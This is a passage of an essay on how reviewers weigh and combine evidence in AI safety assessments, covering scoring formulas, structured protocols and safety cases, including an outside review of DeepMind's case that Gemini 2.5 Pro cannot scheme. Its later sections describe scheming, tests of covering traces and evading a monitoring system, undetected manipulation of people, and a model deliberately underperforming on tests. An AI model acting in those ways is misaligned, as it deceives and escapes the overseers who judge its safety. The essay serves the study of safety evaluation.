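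How a chart expresses its entries also matters. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, note that people give too much weight to how strong a result looks and too little to the number of cases behind it. They recommend writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because psychology research has found that people make fewer errors with counts. They apply this research to machine learning but ran no new experiments. Still, the change is easy to make, and it would show a score of 15% as "6 out of 40" or "60 out of 400", depending on the number of attempts.

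### Open to criticism

None of these trials recruited people who evaluate AI systems. Among their participants, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) improved neither accuracy nor consistency. Working in steps improved both when people judged diamonds and cars, and rearranging documents removed an order effect without a clear gain in accuracy. A team testing a new chart should therefore measure accuracy and consistency separately, since reviewers who copy the same overlapping benchmarks into the same form can agree with one another and still be wrong.

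Charts have a third possible benefit, which the trials didn't really test. Heuer argued that a matrix shows colleagues exactly where they disagree. Two reviewers of the dossier who give verdicts of 63% and 85% might argue about the model in general. With a score sheet, they can see that they differ only on the red-team finding and ask the red team for its transcripts.

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this kind of scrutiny. The software breaks documents into the parts of an argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished. For a safety claim, the grounds might be a refusal score, and the warrant would be the assumption that refusing benchmark prompts predicts refusing real requests. A rebuttal might be that the model recognised the test. A colleague can accept the score but reject the warrant. A language model can propose changes to the argument,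 but they take effect only when a person accepts them.

Four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, tried the software. Vink and colleagues conclude that it makes arguments easier to inspect, compare and revise, but they didn't test whether the experts reached better conclusions. The experts wanted to separate an item's role in an argument from its standing, which depends on factors such as the authority of its source and how recent it is. A safety reviewer would need the same distinction, because a red-team finding can be central to an argument even if it concerns a model version that the developer has since replaced.

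## Fixed formulas compared with overall impressions

Reviewing a safety file involves collecting evidence and combining it into a verdict, two jobs that are easy to confuse. Collecting evidence includes running tests and deciding whether a red-team finding is serious. Either job can rely on judgment or on a fixed procedure. For example, a formula can add a specialist's grade for a model's biology work to other scores, and a reviewer can form an overall judgment from scores that a computer produced.

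Experts can be good at coding evidence but bad at combining it. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, later a co-author of the belief-adjustment model, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that used the doctors' codings predicted survival. The psychologist Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), concludes from this and similar studies that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it.

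The items in a formula can be subjective. In 1941, Wittman combined 30 ratings of schizophrenic patients, some of them highly interpretive, into a scale for predicting the outcome of electroshock therapy. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 85% of the patients who did not improve, compared with 49% for the hospital's psychiatrists.

### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the systematic comparison of formulas with expert judgment in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or better. Almost all the studies were about predicting success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. In passages reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl warns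 that some researchers had tested a formula on the same people they used to fit it, and that little was known about the skill of the experts.

The formula in the earliest of these comparisons, from 1928, was a simple count. For each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime, favoured success on parole. When the formula predicted success, it was right 76% of the time, slightly less often than two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists had also left some cases undecided.

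By the 1990s there were far more studies, and Grove and Meehl (1996) summarise 136 of them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The studies cover outcomes from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Grove and Meehl treated a difference in accuracy as meaningful if it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and there was no meaningful difference in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and neither their experience nor their training made much difference.

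The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. The advantage is real but modest. Grove and Meehl count ties in favor of formulas because formulas are cheaper, and Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That argument is weaker in safety review, where the testing probably costs much more than the final discussion.

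Advocates of formulas have also interpreted some results too favourably. In a 1943 study of college grades, the correlation between predictions and grades among 73 men was 0.35 for counsellors and 0.45 for an equation. Meehl's book reports no significant difference between the two methods, but the 1996 paper calls the difference for men significant. The book's interpretation seems safer with so few students.

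The gap looks larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that predicted promotion, supervisors' ratings, training performance, and grades. According to the abstract, as quoted by Decision Science News, formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, and holistic judgment did worse even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

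### Why crude weights do so well

A formula needs weights, but Dawes found that it is often unnecessary to fit them to past cases with known outcomes. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in five studies. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no relationship.

| What the study predicted | Experts or other judges | Formula imitating each judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
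|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not given |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every study, and better than fitted weights in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Fitted weights won in the first study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores. The studies of students' grades had only 90 students and 10 variables, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per variable to outperform equal weights.

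Equal weights work because moderate changes to the weights hardly change the result. Take two unrelated scores, X and Y, on a common scale with a variance of 1. One reviewer counts Y double and another counts X double. The correlation between their totals is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(X+2Y,\;2X+Y)}{\text{var}(X+2Y)} = \frac{2+2}{1+4} = 0.8$$

and it is higher still if X and Y tend to rise together. But it matters a great deal to get the direction of each item right, and to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas, so equal weights are best seen as a fallback for when there are too few cases to fit anything better.

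Formulas that imitate a judge help explain where experts go wrong. A researcher fits such a formula to a person's past judgments, then uses it in place of the person. In the first study, these formulas beat 26 of the 29 clinicians they were modelled on, although they contained only the clinicians' own policies. The formulas applied those policies the same way every time, while the clinicians were inconsistent. Dawes then found that random weights with the correct signs did about as well on average as the weights taken from the judges. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from consistency rather than from insight in the experts' weights.

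One apparent exception involved 43 bank loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Their predictions were correct 74% of the time, compared with 72% for formulas modelled on them. After another researcher rescaled some very skewed financial ratios, most of the formulas were more accurate than the officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct 80% of the time.

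### Three rules for one dossier

The invented dossier from earlier contains four favourable items and a serious red-team finding. Different fixed formulas give it different verdicts.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable minus unfavourable items, pass above 0 | 4 − 1 = +3 | Pass |
| Weighted sum, pass above 0 (capability test 2, red-team finding 3, others 1) | 5 − 3 = +2 | Pass |
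| Veto on any serious finding | One serious finding | Fail |

Once the items are coded, the reviewer can apply each rule without judgment, but whoever chose the rule had already decided whether good results can make up for bad ones. The second refusal benchmark fully offsets the red-team finding in the count, while the weighted sum needs three such benchmarks to offset it. If the finding's weight rises from 3 to 6, the total becomes −1 and the dossier fails. Any weight above 5 would fail this dossier however good the other results were, so a veto is the same as a weighted sum in which one weight exceeds all the others combined.

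The log-odds score sheet is also a weighted sum. Its weights come from likelihood ratios, and its pass mark depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so the corrected dossier can pass or fail depending on that harm.

Letting a good result offset a bad one makes most sense when both concern the same harm. A strong clean result from a second red team can reasonably offset a doubtful failure found by the first. But a model that reliably refuses questions about weapons is no less likely to steal credentials, so a good score on weapons shouldn't cancel a bad score on credential theft. A developer could therefore add up the evidence within each type of harm and require a pass on every type.

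Both simple rules also create bad incentives. A developer can raise the count by adding a third refusal benchmark that repeats the first two. A veto penalises thorough testing. If each red-team campaign has a 10% chance of producing a serious finding against a model that is safe enough, one campaign would wrongly block 10% of such models, and ten independent campaigns would block 65%. The developer can avoid this by defining "serious" narrowly in advance and requiring testers to reproduce the finding before it triggers the veto.

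### Delaying the overall view

Many reviewers would resist a formula that made the decision for them. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony propose a compromise in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They call it the Mediating Assessments Protocol, or MAP, and designed it for choices such as whether to buy a company. It has three steps:

1. Before looking at the evidence, list a handful of dimensions that matter to the decision.
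2. Score each dimension separately, using only the evidence on that dimension, and keep the people who score it from influencing one another.
3. Discuss the overall decision only when all the scores are on display, unless someone finds a fact that would end the matter, such as accounting fraud.

In remarks published by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition". This should reduce the coherence shifts described earlier, because a person who scores the capability tests without seeing the red-team finding can't adjust the scores to fit that finding.

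For the dossier, a team might separately score refusal, behaviour under test, resistance to attack and dangerous capability. The two refusal benchmarks would then contribute one score, which avoids counting them twice. But separate scoring can hide links between dimensions. For example, if the model recognised one test as a test, this may weaken the evidence on several dimensions, and the people scoring the other dimensions wouldn't know. Someone has to look for such links before the final discussion.

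Kahneman and his co-authors advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject frameworks that make decisions mechanical. This is a reason to expect people to accept MAP, but not to expect better verdicts from it. Research on formulas suggests that a weighted total would often produce better verdicts than the final discussion. Kahneman and his co-authors do recommend evaluating make-or-break dimensions first.

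The article's evidence for MAP is mostly indirect. Dozens of studies have found that structured job interviews, which score several traits separately, lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. Kahneman built an early structured interview for the Israeli Army in 1956 that scored six traits separately, including punctuality and sense of duty. The plain average of the scores predicted recruits' later performance better than interviewers' overall impressions had. An impression formed after the separate scoring was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. The article also describes a venture capital firm whose members said that MAP saved time and had improved several investment decisions, though measurable effects would take years to appear.

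The army result suggests that intuition can add something to a formula, but an older study that Meehl reviewed suggests the opposite. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students. Those who knew a formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, although this result was only borderline significant. The difference between the two studies may depend on whether the impression counts as one more score or replaces the total. A safety team could test this by recording the formula's result and the reviewers' judgment separately.

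### Several reviewers

Asking several people is another way to reduce inconsistency. Kahneman and his co-authors report that organisations that check often find differences of 50% or more between evaluations of the same case by professionals who are supposed to be interchangeable. Kahneman and Sibony later explain in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* that the protocol's primary objective was to reduce this random variation, or noise.

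Suppose that each reviewer's probability of safety varies around some common value with a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ. The standard deviation of the average of *n* reviewers is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If σ is 12 percentage points and reviewers' errors are independent, averaging four reviewers' ratings reduces the error to 6 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging four ratings reduces it only to 9.5, and no number of reviewers can get it below 8.5. Reviewers who read the same developer's summary first, or discuss the case before rating it, will probably have correlated errors. Collecting written ratings before the meeting takes little effort and helps keep the errors more independent.

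Averaging also assumes that the reviewers have seen the same evidence. Suppose two reviewers start from even odds, and each reads a different, independent result with a likelihood ratio of 4. Each arrives at a probability of 80%, so their average is also 80%. But the two results together justify odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Reviewers who divide up the evidence should therefore multiply their likelihood ratios instead of averaging their final probabilities.

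### When nobody knows the right answer

The strongest objection to using formulas for frontier AI is that almost nobody knows which past models were unsafe. By Dawes's rule of thumb, fitting weights for five items would require 75 to 100 models with known outcomes. Even with that many models, the absence of a disaster wouldn't show that a model was safe, since luck or safeguards might have prevented one.

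Dawes discusses a similar problem in graduate admissions, where a university wants to predict success decades later but can't measure it. He recommends picking the variables that should matter, making sure whether each counts for or against an applicant, and adding them up. Researchers used a similar method in Denver in the 1970s, when officials and civil rights groups disagreed about a new type of bullet for the police. They asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted all three equally. This identified a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the existing one, and all sides accepted it.

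However, Denver was choosing the best of several bullets, and universities choose the best applicants. Dawes defends his use of correlations by arguing that most social choices are comparative in this way, but a release decision usually isn't. Equal weights might rank ten models well without showing whether even the best is safe enough, so someone has to choose the pass mark by judgment. The studies also concern fairly common outcomes such as poor grades, and their findings may not apply to catastrophes that happen once in thousands of uses. The reference models mentioned earlier, which have a known dangerous capability, could supply a few known outcomes for checking a formula.

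The strength of a test as evidence also changes as models improve. A clean behavioural test was better evidence when models rarely recognised tests, so a formula from that time would now give it too much weight. Clinicians had a similar worry, that a formula from one hospital might not work in another. Grove and Meehl reply that formulas usually lose only some accuracy in a new setting, and that experts' informal rules have the same problem. Safety reviewers have it too, since their intuitions also come from older models. But the limited loss of accuracy between hospitals is less reassuring here, because two groups of psychiatric patients probably differ less than a model that can't recognise a test and one that can. It would be sensible to give a formula an expiry date and review its items for each new generation of models.

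A formula can't account for unusual facts that its designers didn't anticipate. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, so nobody should trust the formula. The risk is that experts will see such exceptions too often. Suppose a formula classifies 80 of 100 models correctly, and a reviewer reverses ten of its classifications. The reversals improve accuracy only if more than five of them are among the formula's 20 mistakes, and ten chosen at random would include about two.

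Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overruling a formula, although they knew of no study that had tested whether such a policy works. A broken leg is a convincing reason to overrule a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema, because both the fact and its consequence are certain. A reproduced escape from a sandbox meets the same standard if the safety claim is that the model can't escape. A reviewer's feeling that a transcript sounds evasive doesn't, because it is uncertain both whether the model was evasive and what that would imply about its safety.

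The argument for rarely overriding a formula counts all mistakes equally, which a safety reviewer shouldn't do. If releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as delaying a safe one, the reviewer should release a model only if the chance that it is safe is above about 91%. A new fact that leaves a 15% chance of danger is therefore enough to stop the release, even though the formula's "pass" is still probably right. A high threshold for overriding the formula makes more sense when the override would allow a release than when it would block one.

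### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

AI developers currently collect most evidence by fixed procedures and mostly combine it by judgment. Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 produced several numbers, but the company's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds are not numerical, and it has not published a formula for converting the results into a verdict.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and released it with tighter restrictions, so safeguards could compensate for a dangerous capability. It is less clear what rule led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI referred to both a trade-off, which suggests that better task completion could have offset some loss of reliability, and a bar, which suggests a minimum standard that no other improvement could offset. Outsiders can't tell which of these rules OpenAI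 would apply to the next model.

A developer could remove much of this ambiguity by writing down, before testing, which results count against release, which ones can offset each other, and who may overrule the total. However, the developer might train the model just enough to clear a published pass mark. Giving the rule privately to an outside evaluator wouldn't prevent this, but the evaluator could tell whether anyone had changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

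## Weighing evidence inside a safety case

A scoring formula specifies how to combine results, but not why any of them should count as evidence of safety. A safety case gives those reasons. Its writers start with the claim they want to establish, break it into smaller claims, and state which evidence supports each one and what else must be true for that support to hold. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 and other industries followed.

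### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a safety case about cyberattacks, using invented details. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A lower-level claim is that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the company shuts the model down within one more.

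The days add up to seven only if no time passes between the steps. That condition is a side-claim, and whoever writes the case should state it because it is an obvious place for the argument to fail. The evidence needs side-claims too. For example, a successful shutdown drill supports the third subclaim only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

A defeater is a specific doubt about part of the case, and it can take three forms. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of attacks that went unnoticed for months. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as incomplete logs from the drill. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. For example, the drill may have gone well, but executives might hesitate in a real emergency because a shutdown would cost so much.

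Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds rules for deciding when such a case is good enough. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. They say reviewers should examine the positive argument, then the defeaters, then any remaining doubts, and accept the case only if no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

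This amounts to a pooling rule. Once the evidence for a claim is weighty enough, reviewers treat the claim as true and reason from it by ordinary logic. An unrefuted defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one, so a single open doubt works like the veto in the previous section. Minor doubts can stay open if someone assesses and accepts the remaining risk.

The rule's weakness is that it doesn't count the small doubts that remain once a claim passes the threshold. If seven independent claims each pass with a 95% chance of being true and the conclusion needs all of them, the chance that all seven are true is only about 70%.

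### Passing confidence up the argument

The obvious remedy is to keep the probabilities and carry them upwards. Barrett and colleagues do this for the seven-day claim, with made-up numbers.

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

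They also give 0.8 to the side-claim that no time passes between steps. If all seven numbers are independent, confidence in the seven-day claim is

$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \times 0.8 \approx 0.17$$

A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each component, which is 1 minus the component's probability. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed this sum. Here the sum is 1.5, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero.

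Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the bound from summing the doubts holds even if the components depend on one another. The conclusion also can't be more probable than its least probable component, so a reviewer who doesn't know how the components are related can say only that confidence lies between 0 and 60%.

Reaching 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, by either method. Few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day, and the seven-day claim is only a fragment of the full case.

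Multiplication can also penalise careful work, because every uncertain claim lowers the total. A team that lists 14 assumptions at 99.3% each ends up with 90%, while a team that has the same doubts but lists only seven of the assumptions gets 95%. The formula also assumes that every claim is necessary, but some evidence supports the conclusion independently of the other claims and should raise confidence.

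The starting numbers are also hard to get. Barrett and colleagues tried to get them from 50 copies of the now obsolete GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, received a summary of all the answers, and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. Across ten runs on eight defeaters, the estimates were fairly stable, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

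Stable answers can still be wrong, because copies of one model share its mistakes. The model gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, so it may give much the same answer to any plausible doubt. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But a forecaster who always states the average rate can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

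More elaborate methods also have problems. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence and slightly altered the inventors' examples. Rushby (2017) reported in a talk that all 12 could then give implausible results. He argues that this happened because the methods treated a case as a collection of evidence and ignored its logic. His explanation seems plausible, though he has a competing method.

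Many practitioners also doubt quantitative methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. The methods they used most were peer review, defeaters and checklists. By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. At most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and their preferences don't show that peer review gives better verdicts.

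Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend a more modest use of the numbers, which is to compare parts of a case. In the seven-day example, Barrett and colleagues suppose that refuting a doubt about detection would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting one about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. Even if nobody believes the 0.17 is accurate, a team with time for one investigation should probably start with detection.

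A single probability also can't distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, instead use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

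One observation for a claim and one against it leave 50% uncertainty, while 49 of each leave 2%, although the probability is 50% in both cases. The method has separate rules for independent and overlapping evidence. Two independent sets of eight passes give 89% belief, but two overlapping sets give only 80%, the same as one set. Someone still has to decide whether the sets overlap. Herd and colleagues illustrate the method with an example but don't test whether it improves judgment.

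Bloomfield and Rushby have since proposed a method that treats subclaims differently depending on how independent and diverse they are (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). They also suggest that if a decision needs a probability, the claim itself should state it. Evidence can directly support or contradict a claim such as "The chance of an attack costing over a billion dollars is below 1%."

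### Measuring the weight of evidence

Before accepting a claim at the lowest level of a safety case, reviewers must decide whether its evidence is strong enough. They can use a confirmation measure to assess how much the evidence itself contributed. The claim's probability after they see the evidence is a poor guide, because it may have been high beforehand.

One such measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Turing counted in decibans. Another is the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure. For a claim C and evidence E, with ¬C meaning "not C", it is

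$$K = \frac{P(E \mid C) - P(E \mid \neg C)}{P(E \mid C) + P(E \mid \neg C)} = \frac{LR - 1}{LR + 1}$$

A likelihood ratio of 3 gives 2/4, or 0.5.

| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −4.8 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.998 |

Both measures rank evidence in the same order, and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure is easier to read because it has a fixed range from −1 to 1. But its values can't be added. Two independent items at 0.5 have a combined likelihood ratio of 9, which gives 0.8, not 1. Likelihood ratios of 100 and 1,000 also get almost the same value, even though the difference could affect whether a system should be released when the possible harm is very large.

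Neither measure includes the prior odds or how much harm a mistake would do, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for "weighty enough". Reviewers also miss overlap unless they judge each item in light of the earlier ones. A second item adds most when, even after seeing the first, a reviewer would not expect it if the claim were false. For example, reports from companies' security teams would add a lot to monitoring of criminal chat groups if each source tended to catch new cyberattacks that the other missed.

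Evidence that looks impressive can also have a measure of zero. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's original manifesto, discusses evidence that depends on a system's requirements and on an oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure for such evidence is zero without further evidence about both. An LLM judge is an oracle in this sense, so a refusal score is weak evidence until someone has checked the judge. *Assurance 2.0* mostly advises against numerical values and recommends rating the probabilities as low, medium or high.

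### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knew its own circumstances and could use that knowledge. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini lacked at least one of the two.

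*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument. Each worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had expertise in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them.

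After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts without a set structure. The team then applied Assurance 2.0. They checked the logic, modelled the system, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails to justify its conclusion.

The weighing used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

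| Question about the evidence | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the tasks measure the ability that matters? | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Does the model do badly on the tasks? | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Does the model lack the ability? | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the stronger claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

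The gap has different causes in the two sets of tests. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers found two informative, one on covering up traces and one on evading a monitoring system. A model could fail a third, about breaking rules in a long strategic task, just because it plans badly. The reviewers considered the other two weak evidence about stealth, and elsewhere they count both as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one, on sabotaging decisions, models swayed people 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

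The reviewers counted the 11 tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. All 11 took place mostly within a single session, so they could miss awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that an AI would need top human-level stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops nearly all human employees from causing severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents in reply. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is weaker because the reviewers' own definition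 of severe harm was losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, among other criteria.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. Many of their criticisms, such as those about undefined terms and missing side-claims, would matter less in an exploratory paper. They describe the gaps as typical of the field.

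It is also unclear how much the structured method contributed. Many of the later findings were already among the doubts from the first, unstructured reading, at least when the team pooled everyone's notes. The team never fully analyzed four significant points from that reading, including that the case covers the model's ability to scheme but not its tendency to do so. The method did produce the grades, the detailed list of defeaters and the counter-cases. But Bloomfield helped invent the method, and no second team reviewed the case without it, so the paper's conclusion that the method succeeded needs an independent check.

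### Why the weights didn't help much

The two team members who weighed the evidence found the process valuable because it made them examine the tests from several angles, but they called the outputs "not directly useful". For three reasons, the paper reports no likelihood ratios.

First, the probabilities would have been highly subjective. Nobody has measured how often a model with dangerous stealth fails these tests, so any ratio would mostly reflect the reviewer's opinion.

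Overlap between tests makes this worse. Suppose each failed test of situational awareness has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of DeepMind's claim. If the reviewer treats all eleven tests as independent, the combined ratio is about 86, but it falls to about 3.4 if the reviewer counts only three as distinct.

Finally, the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use, not about arithmetic. The structure of the argument can matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 20% chance of having dangerous stealth abilities and an independent 20% chance of having enough situational awareness. If severe harm requires both, the risk is 4%. The reviewers argued that one might be enough, for example because a prompt can supply information that the model would otherwise have to find out. If either is enough,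 the risk is 36%. Both figures assume independence, which wouldn't hold if the model deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests.

So the reviewers had good reason not to publish a precise ratio, but grades in words are ambiguous. The paper doesn't specify how strong "weak confirmation" is, so one reader could take it to mean a ratio of 1.2 and another a ratio of 2. Over four independent items, the first reader would get a combined ratio of about 2 and the second would get 16. A range of ratios, as suggested earlier for disputed items, would have been clearer.

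### When the developer writes the case

A developer's staff usually write its safety case, and they know which conclusion the company would prefer. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper describes this as motivated reasoning, in which people try to reach a particular judgment instead of an accurate one. Staff may choose tests that the model is likely to fail, or stop looking for objections once the argument seems complete. Diemert and colleagues cite accident research that attributes severe accidents partly to confirmation bias in assurance cases.

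Feakins and colleagues think the way AI researchers use safety cases makes this more likely. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers develop the case alongside the system, so it can change the design. Frontier AI cases mostly justify a finished model by reporting that tests found nothing wrong. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision that someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the published cyber case that Barrett and colleagues expanded, because it attaches evidence directly to a claim with no argument that the evidence supports it.

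A safety case written at the end of development has less chance of changing anything. But a record of careful development is strong evidence only if careful developers reliably produce safer models. Aircraft engineers can often predict how a design choice will affect safety, while AI developers are much less able to predict what a model will do from how they trained it. AI safety cases will therefore probably have to rely more on tests of the finished product than aviation safety cases do.

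In a counter-case, someone has the job of attacking the safety argument. The DeepMind reviewers wrote three. In one, they argued that the tests couldn't justify the safety claim; in another, that DeepMind had relied on human oversight without describing or testing it; and in the third, that no product test is enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls updates. The reviewers argued only that DeepMind hadn't ruled out severe harm from Gemini, not that Gemini would cause it.

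This probably corrects some of the developer's bias, because the reviewers found objections that DeepMind hadn't listed. But they set out to show that the system wasn't safe, which is motivated reasoning in the other direction. The first counter-case contains six sub-arguments, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. If each had an independent 20% chance of looking convincing against a perfectly sound case, at least one would look convincing 74% of the time. The reviewers also apply some very demanding standards. They note that safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this through testing from the outside alone. That is a serious objection to relying on such tests, but it applies to every frontier model, so it can't help a reviewer tell safer models from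 more dangerous ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether refuting a defeater should add to confidence in a safety case. Some think it only returns the case to where it was before anyone raised the doubt, while others think the case deserves extra credit for surviving the challenge. Some methods record this credit as a count, such as 8 defeaters resolved out of 10, but adding and answering 90 trivial doubts would raise that to 98 out of 100.

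The credit a safety case earns by surviving a challenge should depend on the challenger's skill, as it does when a red team fails to break a model. Suppose an outside team would find a fatal flaw in 80% of unsound cases and wrongly report one in 10% of sound cases. If it reports no fatal flaw, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 in favour of the case being sound. For a friendlier team that would find a flaw in only 20% of unsound cases, with the same rate of false reports, the ratio is about 1.1.

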